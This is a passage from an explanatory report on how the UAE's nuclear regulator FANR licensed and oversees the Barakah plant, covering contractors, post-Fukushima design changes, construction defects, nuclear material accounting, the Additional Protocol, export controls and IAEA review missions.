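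However, the institute had its own interest in the design. It had already approved the design at home, and a serious flaw found in Abu Dhabi would have raised doubts about that decision. Its country was also trying to establish itself as a reactor exporter. The IAEA team found a more specific problem, a case in which the institute "appeared to be providing a service to ENEC", the company FANR was regulating. The team didn't describe the service, but it told FANR to watch for conflicts of interest.

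The IAEA team also had a conflict of interest, though a smaller one. One of the five reviewers it assigned to FANR's licensing and safety assessment worked for the Korean institute, and was helping to judge whether FANR made proper use of the institute's work. Regulators routinely lend staff for these reviews, and the other four reviewers came from Brazil, Belgium, Australia and Cuba.

### The contractors and the missing person-years

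FANR hired three groups of companies and research institutes as technical support organisations. Many of their members did similar work for other regulators. One group combined Baynuna Nuclear Energy Services, an Abu Dhabi company, with Information Systems Laboratories, which supports the US regulator. Another included the American firm Numark, the Canadian nuclear safety business of AMEC, Germany's TÜV Nord and Finland's VTT research centre. Through the third, Riskaudit, FANR hired French and German institutes that advise on reactor safety in their own countries.

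This mix gave FANR reviewers who were independent of the Korean programme. But they might have had other clients in the industry, so FANR asked bidders to identify possible conflicts of interest and required contractors to disclose any that arose later. Disclosure works only if the contractor recognises the conflict and reports it.

A regulator that buys half its analysis must be able to judge its quality. The IAEA team thought FANR could, because experienced staff checked the contractors' work. The team was less satisfied with inspections, where FANR had no explicit procedure for supervising and evaluating consultants.

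The published figures for the size of the review conflict. In December 2011 the IAEA team reported that the three contracts provided for about 18 person-years of work, half the total effort, which implies a total of about 36. After the decision, FANR said that more than 200 of its staff and outside experts had spent over 150 person-years on the review. The claim appears in slides by Viktorsson (2012), in *Establishing a Regulatory Process, Participants and Rules*, and in FANR's announcement of the licence.

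The two figures seem hard to reconcile. If contractors did 18 of the 150 person-years, FANR staff did the other 132 in about a year and a half, which would take roughly 88 people working on nothing else. FANR had only about 30 technical reviewers on the application. If contractors did half, they put in 75 person-years, about four times the 18 that their contracts provided for when the IAEA team visited in December 2011. That visit was seven months before the board's decision.

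The two figures therefore conflict, unless they measure different things. FANR may have counted managers, security and safeguards staff, preparation before the application arrived, or extra contract work after December 2011. The IAEA team's figure is more consistent with the number of reviewers FANR had. The larger figure should not be used to estimate how many people another country would need.

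### Fukushima in the middle of the review

On 11 March 2011, less than three months after ENEC applied, a tsunami cut off power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant and three reactors melted down. Three days later the South Korean president attended the ground-breaking ceremony at Barakah.

FANR continued the review, set up a task force and told ENEC to submit a special report on weaknesses in the design by 31 December 2011. The report's questions followed the "stress tests" that European regulators were carrying out. ENEC had to consider what would happen if an extreme event cut off both power and cooling, if several reactors were in trouble at once, and if the pools of spent fuel lost cooling. It submitted its assessment late in 2011, according to World Nuclear News' *More groundwork at Braka*.

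The proposed changes dealt with the failures seen in Japan. Batteries would last 16 hours instead of 8, and the site would hold enough generator fuel for 24 hours instead of 8. Connections between the diesel generators would let one take over from another. The building around the spent fuel pool would get devices that remove hydrogen without electricity, since hydrogen had exploded at Fukushima. World Nuclear News' *Construction under way at Barakah* quotes the review's conclusion that, with these improvements, the plant would have "substantial margin" beyond the events it was designed for.

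Viktorsson told the IAEA webinar in 2021 that FANR eventually approved 31 design changes in response to the accident. The number is a poor measure of how much safer the plant became, because a longer-lasting battery and a new valve each count as one change. But the known examples are sensible, and FANR had asked for the report before deciding on the licence, when ENEC had most reason to cooperate.

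### The construction licence and what it left open

FANR's board approved construction of units 1 and 2 on 17 July 2012, a few days after Abu Dhabi's environment agency gave its own approval. Builders poured the first safety-related concrete almost immediately. No country had authorised its first nuclear power plant since China in 1981.

The licence did not allow ENEC to bring in nuclear fuel or run the reactors. It required ENEC to report significant events during construction within 72 hours. ENEC also had to draw up tables of tests for important equipment, showing which test would prove that each safety function worked, and report the test results to FANR.

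Several technical questions were still open. Nuclear Engineering International listed them from the summary of FANR's evaluation:

- ENEC wanted to use a different type of concrete for the containment than the reference plant had.
- The section on severe accidents contained inconsistent data, missing information and incomplete technical justifications. ENEC also had to show that its computer codes were reliable.
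- The reference plant's data on how equipment and its supports would respond to an earthquake were insufficient, so FANR would review certain valves and shock absorbers during construction.
- Much of the detail of the instrument and control system would come later.

Leaving details for the operating licence is normal in a two-stage system, because the builder has not finished the design when construction is licensed. But if the severe accident analysis had shown that the containment needed to be stronger, ENEC would have learned this after pouring much of it. The earthquake finding is more encouraging because it concerned a gap in the Korean plant's own data, which shows that FANR's reviewers could question the design they had chosen as their reference.

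FANR took another 18 months to approve units 3 and 4, and again used about 200 experts, according to Al Bawaba's *Can't get enough?*. Emirates 24/7's *Two more nuclear power reactors for UAE* reported that the board authorised construction on 15 September 2014. Having already reviewed two reactors of the same design apparently saved little time, though the second review may have involved more staff who were still learning.

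### Forged certificates and holes in the concrete

A licence approves the plant described in the application, but builders can depart from that description. In 2012 and 2013, South Korea discovered that suppliers had forged quality certificates for parts used in its own reactors. This was a direct concern for Barakah because Korean companies were building the plant and making many of its components.

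FANR told an IAEA conference in April 2016 that it had inspected Barakah and suppliers' factories for counterfeit and fraudulent parts, and had checked how ENEC and the main contractor looked for them. Thomson reported that it had found no such parts at Barakah so far. This result is reassuring but limited, because a good forgery looks like a genuine certificate and inspectors can test only a sample of parts. Barakah had five resident inspectors at the time, helped by others from Abu Dhabi, on a site where more than 18,000 people had been working the previous autumn.

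In December 2018 the South Korean press reported voids, or empty spaces, in the concrete containment buildings of units 2 and 3. Grease had also leaked through the containment of unit 3, possibly through a crack. The grease protects steel cables that squeeze the concrete so that it can withstand pressure from inside. A void can weaken the wall or let air and moisture reach the steel.

Reviewing the 9,000-page application could not have revealed these voids, because they arose during construction. The usual remedies are to map the voids, fill them and test the building under pressure. FANR licensed unit 2 to operate more than two years after the reports and unit 3 fifteen months later, so it must have accepted either the repairs or ENEC's case that the buildings were strong enough. The evidence behind that decision matters more than the decision itself, because the containment is the last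 barrier between an accident and the surrounding country.

### Three years late

In March 2015 ENEC applied for a licence to operate units 1 and 2, and it still hoped to start unit 1 in 2017. Unit 1 was 87 percent complete in April 2016. By March 2018 ENEC had delayed the start again because of training. The reactor was finished that year, but ENEC had no licence to load fuel.

FANR based its decision on three documents, according to Viktorsson's slides: a safety evaluation of the final design, a report on whether the builders had followed the requirements, and a report on whether the operator was ready. To prove its readiness, the operator had to show that its procedures were in place and that its people could follow them. FANR inspectors then checked samples of the evidence.

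The third report was the hardest to borrow from South Korea. An identical reactor can have an identical safety analysis, but Nawah's teams were new, and their members came from many countries and had never run a plant together. By January 2020 FANR had raised about 400 adverse findings, some technical and others about organisation and management. It issued the licence the following month. Nawah loaded the fuel about two and a half years after the original target of August 2017.

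A finished reactor therefore stood idle for more than a year. It is unclear how much of that delay FANR imposed, because Nawah itself may have decided that its operators needed more time.

### Why unit 2 took eight months

Viktorsson's slides for the IAEA webinar compare the operating-licence reviews of the first two units:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of review | About 5 years | About 8 months |
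| Requests for information | 1,840 | 59 |
| Inspections | 267 | 223 |
| Findings | 463 | 92 |

World Nuclear News' *UAE regulator issues second Barakah operating licence* gives matching figures for unit 2's requests and inspections. The split of the findings is slightly less certain, but it is consistent with the roughly 400 findings that FANR had raised on unit 1 by January 2020.

The difference was only partly the gain in efficiency that FANR described. ENEC had applied for both units together in 2015, so unit 2 got its licence six years after the application. The eight months seem to cover only the work specific to unit 2. By then FANR had spent five years reviewing a shared application for two nearly identical reactors, and it had little reason to repeat its 1,840 questions.

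The inspection figures are a better guide to how much work a regulator can save when a design is repeated. Inspections fell by only about a sixth from unit 1 to unit 2, because FANR could reuse an accident calculation but still had to inspect unit 2's own pumps, cables and concrete. Findings per inspection dropped from about 1.7 to 0.4, most likely because the builders and Nawah had learned from unit 1. Inspectors might also have reported less as they grew used to the plant, but it's impossible to tell from the totals.

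FANR carried out 120 inspections for unit 3 before issuing the licence in June 2022, and 70 percent of the review team were Emirati, Khaleej Times reported. The Emirati share is the clearest sign that the first review had also served as training. It is unclear why unit 3 had only about half as many inspections as unit 2, given the reports of voids in unit 3's containment. FANR may have counted differently or inspected more during construction.

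### Critics of the plant

Qatar complained to the IAEA about the plant's safety in March 2019, a year before unit 1 received its fuel. It called the plant a serious threat to regional stability and the environment, and objected that the UAE had not cooperated with its neighbours on the project. Qatar had political reasons to complain, since the UAE had cut diplomatic ties with it in 2017, but an accident at Barakah could also spread radioactive material across the Gulf.

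The UAE replied that there were no safety problems and that Barakah met the highest standards. FANR could cite more specific evidence: the thicker walls, the changes after Fukushima and the 11 international review missions the IAEA had led by 2021. But those missions looked mainly at institutions and procedures, so a finding that the regulator was well organised did not mean the team had recalculated whether a containment would hold.

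FANR's own reviewers raised the more technical criticism when they found problems with the severe accident analysis. FANR said ENEC would fix them on an agreed schedule. Nuclear Engineering International pointed out that FANR had not disclosed the schedule, and that only the summary of the 2,500-page evaluation was public. FANR had announced in July 2012 that the evaluation itself was on its website.

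If FANR had published the full technical report, even with trade secrets and security details removed, independent engineers could have checked its reasoning. The IAEA team noted that the licensing process also had no public hearings. An engineer in Doha who doubted the containment, or a resident of Sila'a-Ba'aya, the nearest town to the plant, could write to FANR, but there was no occasion when FANR had to answer them.

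## Accounting for nuclear material and applying the Additional Protocol

The UAE has agreed to let foreign inspectors count Barakah's fuel, but an engineer in Doha who doubts the plant's concrete has to rely on FANR's judgement.

FANR keeps the national accounts of nuclear material as the UAE's "state system of accounting and control", according to *UAE Safeguards Experience to Facilitate IAEA Activities* (2024) by Al Suwaidi, Frears and colleagues, who all work at FANR. FANR also licenses the plant, so an operator that falsified its accounts would be deceiving the body that can shut the plant down.

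The UAE's 2003 safeguards agreement requires it to keep accounts of its nuclear material. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), such an agreement covers all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, whoever supplied it. The country first reports what material it has. The IAEA verifies that list, then updates it from later reports and its own inspections.

### From the plant's records to Vienna

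Accounting for nuclear material starts at the plant. FANR's Regulation 10 sets out what companies must do so that the UAE can meet its obligations under the safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol. In May 2015 FANR was preparing three guides to go with the regulation, according to Gulf News' *Public can comment on nuclear guide*. One of them, Guide 15, covered the Additional Protocol and was meant for licence holders that handle nuclear material or do research on the nuclear fuel cycle.

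The basic unit of the accounts is the *material balance area*, a place where staff can record all the nuclear material that enters or leaves and periodically take inventory of what is inside. A reactor, its fresh fuel store and its spent fuel pool together make a convenient one.

When fresh fuel arrives for unit 1, Nawah's staff check the serial number of each assembly against the shipper's papers and enter it in the accounting records. When they move the assembly into the reactor, they record its new position. They also keep operating records, including how much heat the reactor has produced. Engineers can use these to calculate how much uranium the fuel has used up and how much plutonium it has made.

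Nawah passes this information to FANR, which checks it and reports to the IAEA. An *inventory change report* lists what came in, went out or changed. A *material balance report* follows each stocktaking, with a list of what staff found. Under the standard text for safeguards agreements, the IAEA must receive the inventory change report within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change happened, and the material balance report within 30 days of the stocktaking. Other countries have much the same paperwork. For example, the US rule in CustomsMobile's *Accounting reports* requires inventory change reports and material status reports for each area under IAEA safeguards.

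The IAEA can then compare the UAE's report of what it received with the exporter's report of what it sent. If South Korea reported shipping 80 assemblies and the UAE reported receiving 79, one of them would have to explain the difference. To hide an assembly, the UAE would need the exporter's help, or would have to remove the assembly after the IAEA had matched the reports, without inspectors noticing.

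FANR carries out its own inspections. It reported 48 safeguards inspections in 2025, according to Aletihad, but only 36 inspections of all kinds at Barakah. If it counted both on the same basis, at least 12 of the 48 took place somewhere else. Factories and hospitals can also hold small amounts of nuclear material. For example, manufacturers use depleted uranium to shield strong radioactive sources because it is so dense. Nobody could make a bomb from one of these shields, but they are still nuclear material, so FANR has to know where they are.

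FANR's inspections complement the IAEA's. The IAEA cannot fine Nawah or order it to improve its bookkeeping, because its agreement is with the state. FANR can do both, and it can catch a mistake before the UAE has reported it to the IAEA.

### Balancing the books

At each stocktaking, the operator works out whether anything is missing:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing stock*

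The first three terms give the amount expected from the records, and the closing stock is the amount people find when they check.

A Barakah reactor holds 241 fuel assemblies. Suppose that unit 1 has 80 spent assemblies in its pool at the start of the period, and that Nawah then replaces 80 of those in the reactor, about a third of the core. (The real number varies from one refuelling to the next.)

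| | Fresh fuel store | Reactor | Spent fuel pool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 0 | 241 | 80 | 321 |
| After the delivery of 80 fresh assemblies | 80 | 241 | 80 | 401 |
| Closing stock, after refuelling | 0 | 241 | 160 | 401 |

The balance is 321 + 80 − 0 − 401 = 0. The refuelling does not appear in the sum, because an assembly that moves from the reactor to the pool is still in the same material balance area.

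If staff found only 400 assemblies at the end, the balance would be 1. An assembly is more than four metres long and weighs over half a tonne, and a freshly spent one would quickly kill anyone who stood next to it without shielding. So somebody most likely misread a serial number, and staff can check again.

Inspectors need to measure some of the fuel as well as count it, because someone could replace a few of the 236 fuel rods in an assembly with dummies without changing the number of assemblies. One method is to observe the blue glow that spent fuel produces in water, which looks different if fuel is missing or fake. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a partly autonomous robot, now approved for use in storage pools, that observes this glow. The robot makes the check more accurate and exposes staff to less radiation.

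The plutonium in the fuel is also harder to account for than the assemblies. The operator doesn't weigh it, but calculates how much the reactor has made and adds that to the books, much as it would record a delivery. So the count of assemblies at unit 1 can be exact, while the amount of plutonium in kilograms remains an estimate.

### How much material matters

The IAEA measures the importance of a loss of nuclear material in *significant quantities*. One significant quantity is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive.

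| Material | One significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233, which reactors can make from thorium | 8 kg |
| Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

A fresh assembly for Barakah contains about 430 kg of uranium. If 4 percent of that is uranium-235, or about 17 kg, a thief would need five assemblies to get one significant quantity, and an enrichment plant to make it usable in a weapon. Spent fuel is more worrying because an assembly contains roughly 4 to 5 kg of plutonium after a full stay in the reactor, so two assemblies hold at least one significant quantity. The 80 assemblies from the refuelling example would hold between 40 and 50, though extracting the plutonium would require a reprocessing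 plant.

### Why powder and liquid are harder

Staff at a reprocessing plant have to measure plutonium rather than count it, and every measurement has an error. The plutonium is dissolved in acid or ground into powder, and some of it sticks to the inside of pipes.

Imagine a plant that takes in 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and sends out the same amount, with 500 kg inside it at each stocktaking. Its instruments have a typical error of 0.5 percent on what goes in and out, and 1 percent on the stock. That is 40 kg on the receipts, 40 kg on the removals and 5 kg on each of the two stocks. If the errors are independent, the typical error on the whole balance is

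√(40² + 40² + 5² + 5²) ≈ 57 kg

This is about seven significant quantities, so the theft of enough plutonium for several bombs over a year could look like ordinary measurement error. Taking stock every month would cut the error to 8 or 9 kg per balance, but a thief who took 2 kg a month could still go undetected and would have 24 kg by the end of the year.

The IAEA routinely runs statistical evaluations of material balances at plants that handle nuclear material in bulk and hold or process more than one significant quantity. It does so elsewhere only on request. The UAE renounced enrichment and reprocessing and has no plants for either, so FANR, as a new regulator, never had to argue with the IAEA over whether missing material had been stolen or mismeasured. This was a considerable benefit of the renunciation, though probably an unintended one. FANR would lose some of it if the UAE built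 a factory to make fuel assemblies from imported uranium, which its agreement with the United States allows.

### Cameras, seals and fewer visits

IAEA inspectors are not stationed at Barakah, so they rely on equipment between visits. Monitoring is easier while a reactor is running, because its lid is bolted down and nobody can remove fuel without shutting it down. Inspectors can seal the places fuel would have to pass through and use cameras to monitor the spent fuel pool.

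Between July 2024 and June 2025, the IAEA approved the routine use of remote data transmission at the UAE's reactors, so its equipment can now send data from the plant without an inspector travelling there to collect it. The IAEA reported that its digital cameras, electronic seals and other monitoring systems were available more than 99.9 percent of the time across all the countries where it works. But a camera can only show that something unusual has happened, so someone still has to go and find out what it was.

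To decide how often to visit a country, the IAEA works out how the country could obtain bomb material and how long each route would take. It treats routes of two years or less as near term and those of five years or more as long term. The agency focuses most on short routes that use plutonium or highly enriched uranium. To make the estimates comparable between countries, experts from member states helped define a model secret plant with standard processing times.

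The UAE's most obvious route to weapons material would be to reprocess spent fuel from Barakah in a hidden plant. Because the country has renounced reprocessing, it would have to build that plant without experience, which should lengthen the route and reduce the number of inspections the UAE needs.

### What the Additional Protocol adds

Good accounts of declared material do little to reveal material that a government hasn't declared. Iraq had a safeguards agreement while it ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA later acknowledged that the system had until then focused mainly on what governments declared. Its board approved the model for the Additional Protocol in May 1997.

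The protocol requires a government to report on activities that may involve no nuclear material at all:

| What the government declares | What inspectors might learn from it |
|---|---|
| Research on the fuel cycle, even without nuclear material | Someone is developing centrifuges before any uranium has arrived |
| Factories that make listed items, such as centrifuge parts | The country could equip an enrichment plant itself |
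| Uranium mines and plants that concentrate ore | There is a source of uranium outside the ordinary accounts |
| Exports of listed nuclear equipment | Another country is buying equipment it has not explained |
| The buildings on each nuclear site | A building next to a reactor has an unexpected purpose |

Under the model text, the first declarations are due within 180 days. Governments must update most of them every year and report exports every quarter. The IAEA can also ask an importing government to confirm what the exporting government has declared.

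Inspectors can then ask to see places that ordinary inspections would not reach. They normally have to give 24 hours' notice, but if they are already inspecting a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there with two hours' notice, which leaves little time to dismantle a laboratory. They can also wipe surfaces and send the samples for analysis. Uranium dust is hard to remove completely, so analysis may detect it even after a room has been emptied. The government may protect commercial secrets and sensitive information during the visit, provided that the inspectors can still answer their question.

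At Barakah, FANR oversees Nawah, which knows that it has nuclear material and has extensive procedures for it. Under the protocol, FANR may also have to deal with a small workshop that makes precision tubes, holds no nuclear licence and has never heard of FANR. The 2015 draft guide was for FANR's licence holders, who are the easiest to reach but probably not the most likely to leave something out.

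The UAE signed the protocol on 8 April 2009, and it entered into force on 20 December 2010, according to *Inception of the UAE Nuclear Power Programme*. The American condition on nuclear exports therefore delayed them for a year after the US agreement took effect. ENEC applied to build the first two reactors one week after the protocol entered into force.

### The Small Quantities Protocol

The UAE's other protocol, the Small Quantities Protocol, had the opposite effect, because it suspended most of the detailed safeguards rules.

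In 2005 the IAEA decided that the standard text of the Small Quantities Protocol exempted countries from too much. That text suspended even a country's duty to provide an initial list of its nuclear material and the IAEA's right to carry out inspections. The revised text restored both and made the protocol unavailable to any country that has a nuclear facility or plans one. But the changes applied only to countries that agreed to them.

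The UAE kept its protocol for years after ordering four reactors. The protocol stopped operating on 16 February 2017 and formally ended on 6 September 2021, according to the IAEA's *Agreement Between the United Arab Emirates and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2021). The full rules were therefore in force six months before the plant was then due to load its first fuel, and well before the reactor started. The formal ending in 2021 was a formality, and two reactors were already running by then.

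These dates are hard to reconcile with the UAE's promise to the United States to give up the protocol before receiving any American nuclear exports, since Barakah uses some American parts and unit 1 was mostly built by 2017. The United States may have accepted something less than formal cancellation, or the parts may have reached Barakah through South Korea under a different agreement. The delay probably did little harm, since the Additional Protocol had been in force since 2010 and there was no reactor fuel to count, but it is odd given how hard the UAE worked to reassure suppliers.

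Some neighbours took longer. Saudi Arabia cancelled its old-style protocol and Oman amended its own between July 2024 and June 2025. Thirteen countries still had the old-style protocol in June 2025, and the IAEA no longer draws any safeguards conclusion about them.

### What the IAEA has concluded about the UAE

Each year the IAEA publishes a conclusion about every country where it applies safeguards. If a country has no Additional Protocol in force, the IAEA can normally conclude only that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. With the protocol in force, it may eventually reach the "broader conclusion" that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. To do so, it must have found no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

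Al Suwaidi and colleagues report that the UAE received its first broader conclusion for 2022. That was twelve years after the Additional Protocol took effect. The wait is partly understandable, because for most of that period the country was building reactors and had not settled the details of how the IAEA would inspect them. It completed the last of those arrangements in 2021, according to Aletihad's *UAE maintains IAEA’s Broader conclusion for 3rd consecutive year* (2025).

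For 2023, the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 74 states, including the UAE. Kuwait was the only other Gulf monarchy among them. Bahrain had the Additional Protocol in force, but the IAEA had not finished evaluating the country.

The state news agency reported in Aletihad that the UAE received the broader conclusion again for 2024. The IAEA's totals support this. It drew the conclusion for 75 states that year, up from 74 the year before, and mentioned only Morocco as a newcomer. Unless one country dropped out and another returned, all 74 states kept it.

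The UAE earned the IAEA's conclusion that all of its nuclear material was in peaceful use, not only the material it had declared. The news agency understated this by reporting that the conclusion covered all *declared* material, which the IAEA also concludes about countries that have no Additional Protocol.

The broader conclusion lets the IAEA inspect less often, under a regime it calls *integrated safeguards*. The UAE was not among the 70 states under this regime in 2023, but by June 2025 the IAEA had begun to apply it there. Fewer inspections save money for FANR, Nawah and the IAEA, but they make the IAEA more dependent on its cameras and on the accuracy of FANR's accounts.

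In February 2026 Viktorsson, then director general, said that the UAE had fully met the requirements of its agreements with the IAEA. He added that the IAEA had confirmed the broader conclusion "in 2025 for the third consecutive year", according to Aletihad. The IAEA's 2025 confirmation came in a report about 2024. Its board did not discuss the report on 2025 until June 2026, so any claim by Viktorsson about 2025 rested on FANR's own assessment.

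At the board meeting, the EU (2026) noted that the IAEA had drawn the broader conclusion for 75 states for 2025. The EU did not list the states, but the UAE was probably still among them because the total was the same as in the previous year.

Even a confirmed broader conclusion would not prove Viktorsson's whole claim. The conclusion concerns the peaceful use of nuclear material, whereas the agreements also require reports to be on time and free of mistakes. The IAEA considers both when it evaluates a country, but a country could presumably send a report a month late and still get the broader conclusion. The IAEA keeps its full annual report confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the UAE has ever sent a report late.

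Inspections also have limits. "No indication" of secret work means that inspectors looked and found nothing, and they can look only where a government lets them in. In 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, which the IAEA said had seriously affected its work at enrichment plants. The UAE has given no sign that it wants to do anything similar, and refusing inspectors would by itself alarm the suppliers Barakah depends on.

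### Controlling nuclear trade

The broader conclusion covers nuclear material inside the UAE. It offers little reassurance about Washington's worry in 2009 that sensitive equipment was passing through the UAE on its way elsewhere. A centrifuge rotor, for example, contains no uranium, so it never appears in the accounts of nuclear material.

United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, requires every country to control exports and goods in transit that could help spread nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. *Establishment of Nuclear Export Controls in Newcomer States*, by Alsehaimy, Gyane and colleagues, describes Regulation 9, which FANR issued to supplement the UAE's 2007 export control law. The regulation covers both imports and exports. FANR issued an updated version in 2014, according to the Nuclear Security Summit's *National Progress Report*.

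The regulation applies to nuclear material, equipment made for nuclear use and "dual-use" items. Dual-use items are the hardest to police. A reactor pressure vessel has one purpose and is difficult to disguise, but a vacuum pump or very strong steel tube could go to a food factory or an enrichment plant, so the official reviewing an application has to judge the buyer as well as the item. The Additional Protocol offers limited help because its export declarations cover specially designed nuclear equipment and leave out most dual-use goods.

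In 2011, FANR made an arrangement with the Korea Institute of Nuclear Nonproliferation and Control, the South Korean body that works on safeguards and export controls. The institute was a sensible partner because much of the equipment for Barakah came from South Korea. Each controlled shipment needed approval in both countries, and the institute had years of experience with the same kinds of goods.

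Legitimate trade with a known supplier, however, is the easiest kind to oversee. FANR has no staff at the docks to open containers, so it depends on customs officers and border guards, most of whom are not nuclear specialists. Alsehaimy and colleagues, who work for FANR, stress the need for this cooperation. Goods in transit are especially hard to oversee because they may spend a day in a UAE port between two ships, with a foreign seller, a foreign buyer and nobody in the country who would apply to FANR for a licence.

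FANR carried out 98 inspections for import and export controls in 2025, about twice as many as for safeguards. According to Aletihad's *FANR highlights nuclear safety, security achievements in 2025 Annual Report* (2026), it also launched a single digital platform for importing and exporting nuclear and radiological materials. It helped Bangladesh review its trade controls as well. These activities suggest that FANR has a working system for companies that apply for permits.

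But the 98 inspections were meant to check that licence holders followed the rules, and smugglers do not usually hold licences. Growth in the number of inspections and permits therefore cannot show whether the UAE has fixed the weakness that the Khan network exploited. Better evidence would be the number of suspicious shipments that customs officers stopped and what FANR's specialists found in them.

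## Oversight of the running plant, outside reviews and the 2026 drone strike

Since unit 4 entered commercial operation in September 2024, FANR has had no new reactor to license at Barakah. It now has to check that Nawah runs four reactors within the terms of their licences, a job that could last into the 2080s.

### Inspecting four working reactors

FANR had eight resident inspectors at Barakah in June 2026, according to WAM (2026), the state news agency. It had five there in 2016, during construction. Resident inspectors see the plant on ordinary days. They can read the control room log, notice that a pump is still vibrating a week after someone reported it, and ask why. But inspectors who work beside the operator's staff for years may come to trust them too much, so the US regulator limits how long its resident inspectors stay at one plant.

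FANR also carries out planned inspections. Rasheed reported 47 at Barakah in 2024, which covered subjects including refuelling, maintenance and tests at rising power, plus another seven on security. In 2025 FANR carried out 36, which took almost 1,300 person-days, according to WAM. The number probably fell because unit 4 had finished its start-up tests.

An average inspection in 2025 therefore took about 36 person-days, equivalent to six people working for six days. Eight resident inspectors who each worked 220 days a year would put in about 1,760 person-days, so the total of 1,300 person-days probably excludes most of their daily checks.

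FANR also approves the people who run the reactors. By February 2026 it had certified 300 operators and senior operators, more than 40 of them in the previous year. Rasheed had given a total of 268 a year earlier, so some of the 40 were probably promotions or replacements for people who had left.

Unit 1 is also going through its first periodic safety review, which goes further than an inspection by assessing whether the plant is still safe enough as its parts age and knowledge improves. Nawah submitted the review, which covers the design, ageing and safety culture, and FANR was working on its approval in February 2026. A drone hit the site three months later, so the review may need an addition.

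### Events, breaches and what FANR publishes

Inspectors depend on the operator to tell them when something goes wrong. In 2011 an IAEA review team found that FANR had not yet developed criteria for which events licence holders must report, or for when a report should lead to an inspection. Without such criteria, a plant manager can honestly decide that a failed valve is too minor to mention. The 2012 construction licence set a 72-hour deadline for reporting significant events, which dealt with the problem for the building work at Barakah.

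In 2011, the mildest step in FANR's enforcement procedure was a "non-cited violation", which it recorded without a formal notice. Operators usually had 30 days to respond to an inspection report, and FANR checked a sample of their corrections. By the end of 2011, it had recorded only a few non-cited violations against ENEC.

Inspectors could not stop work on the spot. Only the board could order that, or the director general if the board had delegated the power. The IAEA team thought this was wrong for hospitals and industry, where an inspector might find somebody in immediate danger from a radiation source. The rule is easier to defend at a reactor, because interrupting some jobs halfway can be more dangerous than finishing them.

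It is hard to tell how FANR has used these powers since the reactors started. WAM's summary of FANR's annual report for 2025 counts 36 inspections at Barakah and more than 800 elsewhere, but gives no findings, violations or penalties. FANR did share its counts of findings on units 1 and 2 during licensing. A yearly count of findings at the running plant would show whether Nawah is improving. It would also let outsiders notice if inspectors stopped finding anything.

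### How an IRRS mission works

Outsiders check FANR mainly through review missions, and the IRRS mission of 2011 was the broadest. Thirteen regulators from 12 countries took part, with four IAEA staff. Their work followed the usual order for these missions:

| Date in 2011 | Step |
|---|---|
| April | The IAEA trains FANR to assess itself with the agency's software |
| June | The team's leaders agree the scope of the review with FANR |
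| 30 September | FANR sends its self-assessment and supporting documents |
| 4–5 December | The reviewers meet in Abu Dhabi, compare first impressions and begin interviews |
| 6–8 December | They continue the interviews and visit sites |
| 9–12 December | They write the report, hold a few more interviews and give FANR a draft |
| 13 December | The team discusses FANR's comments on the draft |
| 14 December | The team presents its findings and holds a press conference |

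The review relied heavily on FANR's self-assessment. FANR had to judge where it fell short of the standards, and the reviewers then tested its answers in interviews. On enforcement, for instance, FANR admitted that it did not yet fully comply with two IAEA requirements, so the reviewers could focus on what was missing.

The review team made short site visits. Three members spent a day at Barakah, where builders were still preparing the ground. Two watched FANR inspect the American Hospital in Dubai, and one went to a drilling company in Abu Dhabi. Inspections are harder to rehearse than interviews, so watching one is a good test. The reviewers saw FANR's inspectors confirm that licence holders had fixed problems from earlier visits.

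Each finding in the report starts from a passage in the IAEA standards. The team made 18 recommendations and 39 suggestions, and named nine good practices for other countries to copy. The team found that nobody was clearly responsible for ordinary industrial accidents during construction, because the Nuclear Law gave FANR authority only over radiation and nuclear matters. It also suggested an exclusion zone around the plant, so that new housing would not complicate an evacuation.

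### What the follow-up closed and left open

The IAEA sent a team of ten back to Abu Dhabi from 31 January to 8 February 2015. Carl-Magnus Larsson, the head of Australia's radiation safety agency, led the team, as he had in 2011. He knew what the original findings meant, but he was also judging how well FANR had followed his own advice.

The team concluded that FANR had addressed 43 of 48 findings, or 90 percent. But the 2011 report contains 57 recommendations and suggestions, and the IAEA did not explain the smaller number in its announcement. The reviewers may have merged findings that overlapped. If the other nine were still open, FANR would have addressed 75 percent. The IAEA warns in the 2011 report that the number of findings does not measure a regulator's status. The same caution should apply to the number closed, because a finding about record-keeping that FANR can close by writing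 a procedure counts as much as one about spent fuel that needs a government decision.

After the 2015 visit the IAEA announced four main recommendations:

- The government should develop a national policy for spent fuel and radioactive waste.
- It should finish setting up a system of administrative fines.
- FANR and the health authorities should publish diagnostic reference levels, which are typical patient doses that let a hospital see when its own are unusually high.
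- FANR should become better able to apply its rules on transporting radioactive material.

The first three repeat points from 2011 (transport was new to the review), and all three needed action from the government or the health authorities as well as FANR. In 2011 FANR planned to finish its regulation on fines by the end of 2012, but in 2026 it was still writing a general enforcement regulation. Arabian Business' *'Work remains to be done' on UAE nuclear energy project, says IAEA* reports that a different IAEA team told the UAE in 2018 that it still needed to approve and carry out its arrangements for waste. FANR seems to have acted quickly on what it controlled, while findings that needed action from other parts of the state took much longer.

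### The other reviews

TRENDS MENA's *9 licences issued over 13 years for Barakah Nuclear Power Plant* reports that FANR counts 11 IAEA-led missions. FANR had already reached that number by 2021. These include the IRRS mission and its follow-up. The table lists the others that can be identified, along with later visits. It combines a list from the UAE Mission to the IAEA's *UAE Hosts IAEA Occupational Radiation Protection Appraisal Service mission* (2015) with missions announced since.

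| Subject | First review | Later review |
|---|---|---|
| National preparations for nuclear power | 2011 | 2018 |
| Accounting for nuclear material | 2014 | – |
| How FANR preserves its experts' knowledge | 2014 | 2025 |
| Radiation protection of workers | 2015 | 2022 |
| Emergency plans | 2015 | Before unit 1 started |
| Security of nuclear material and sites | After 2015 | – |
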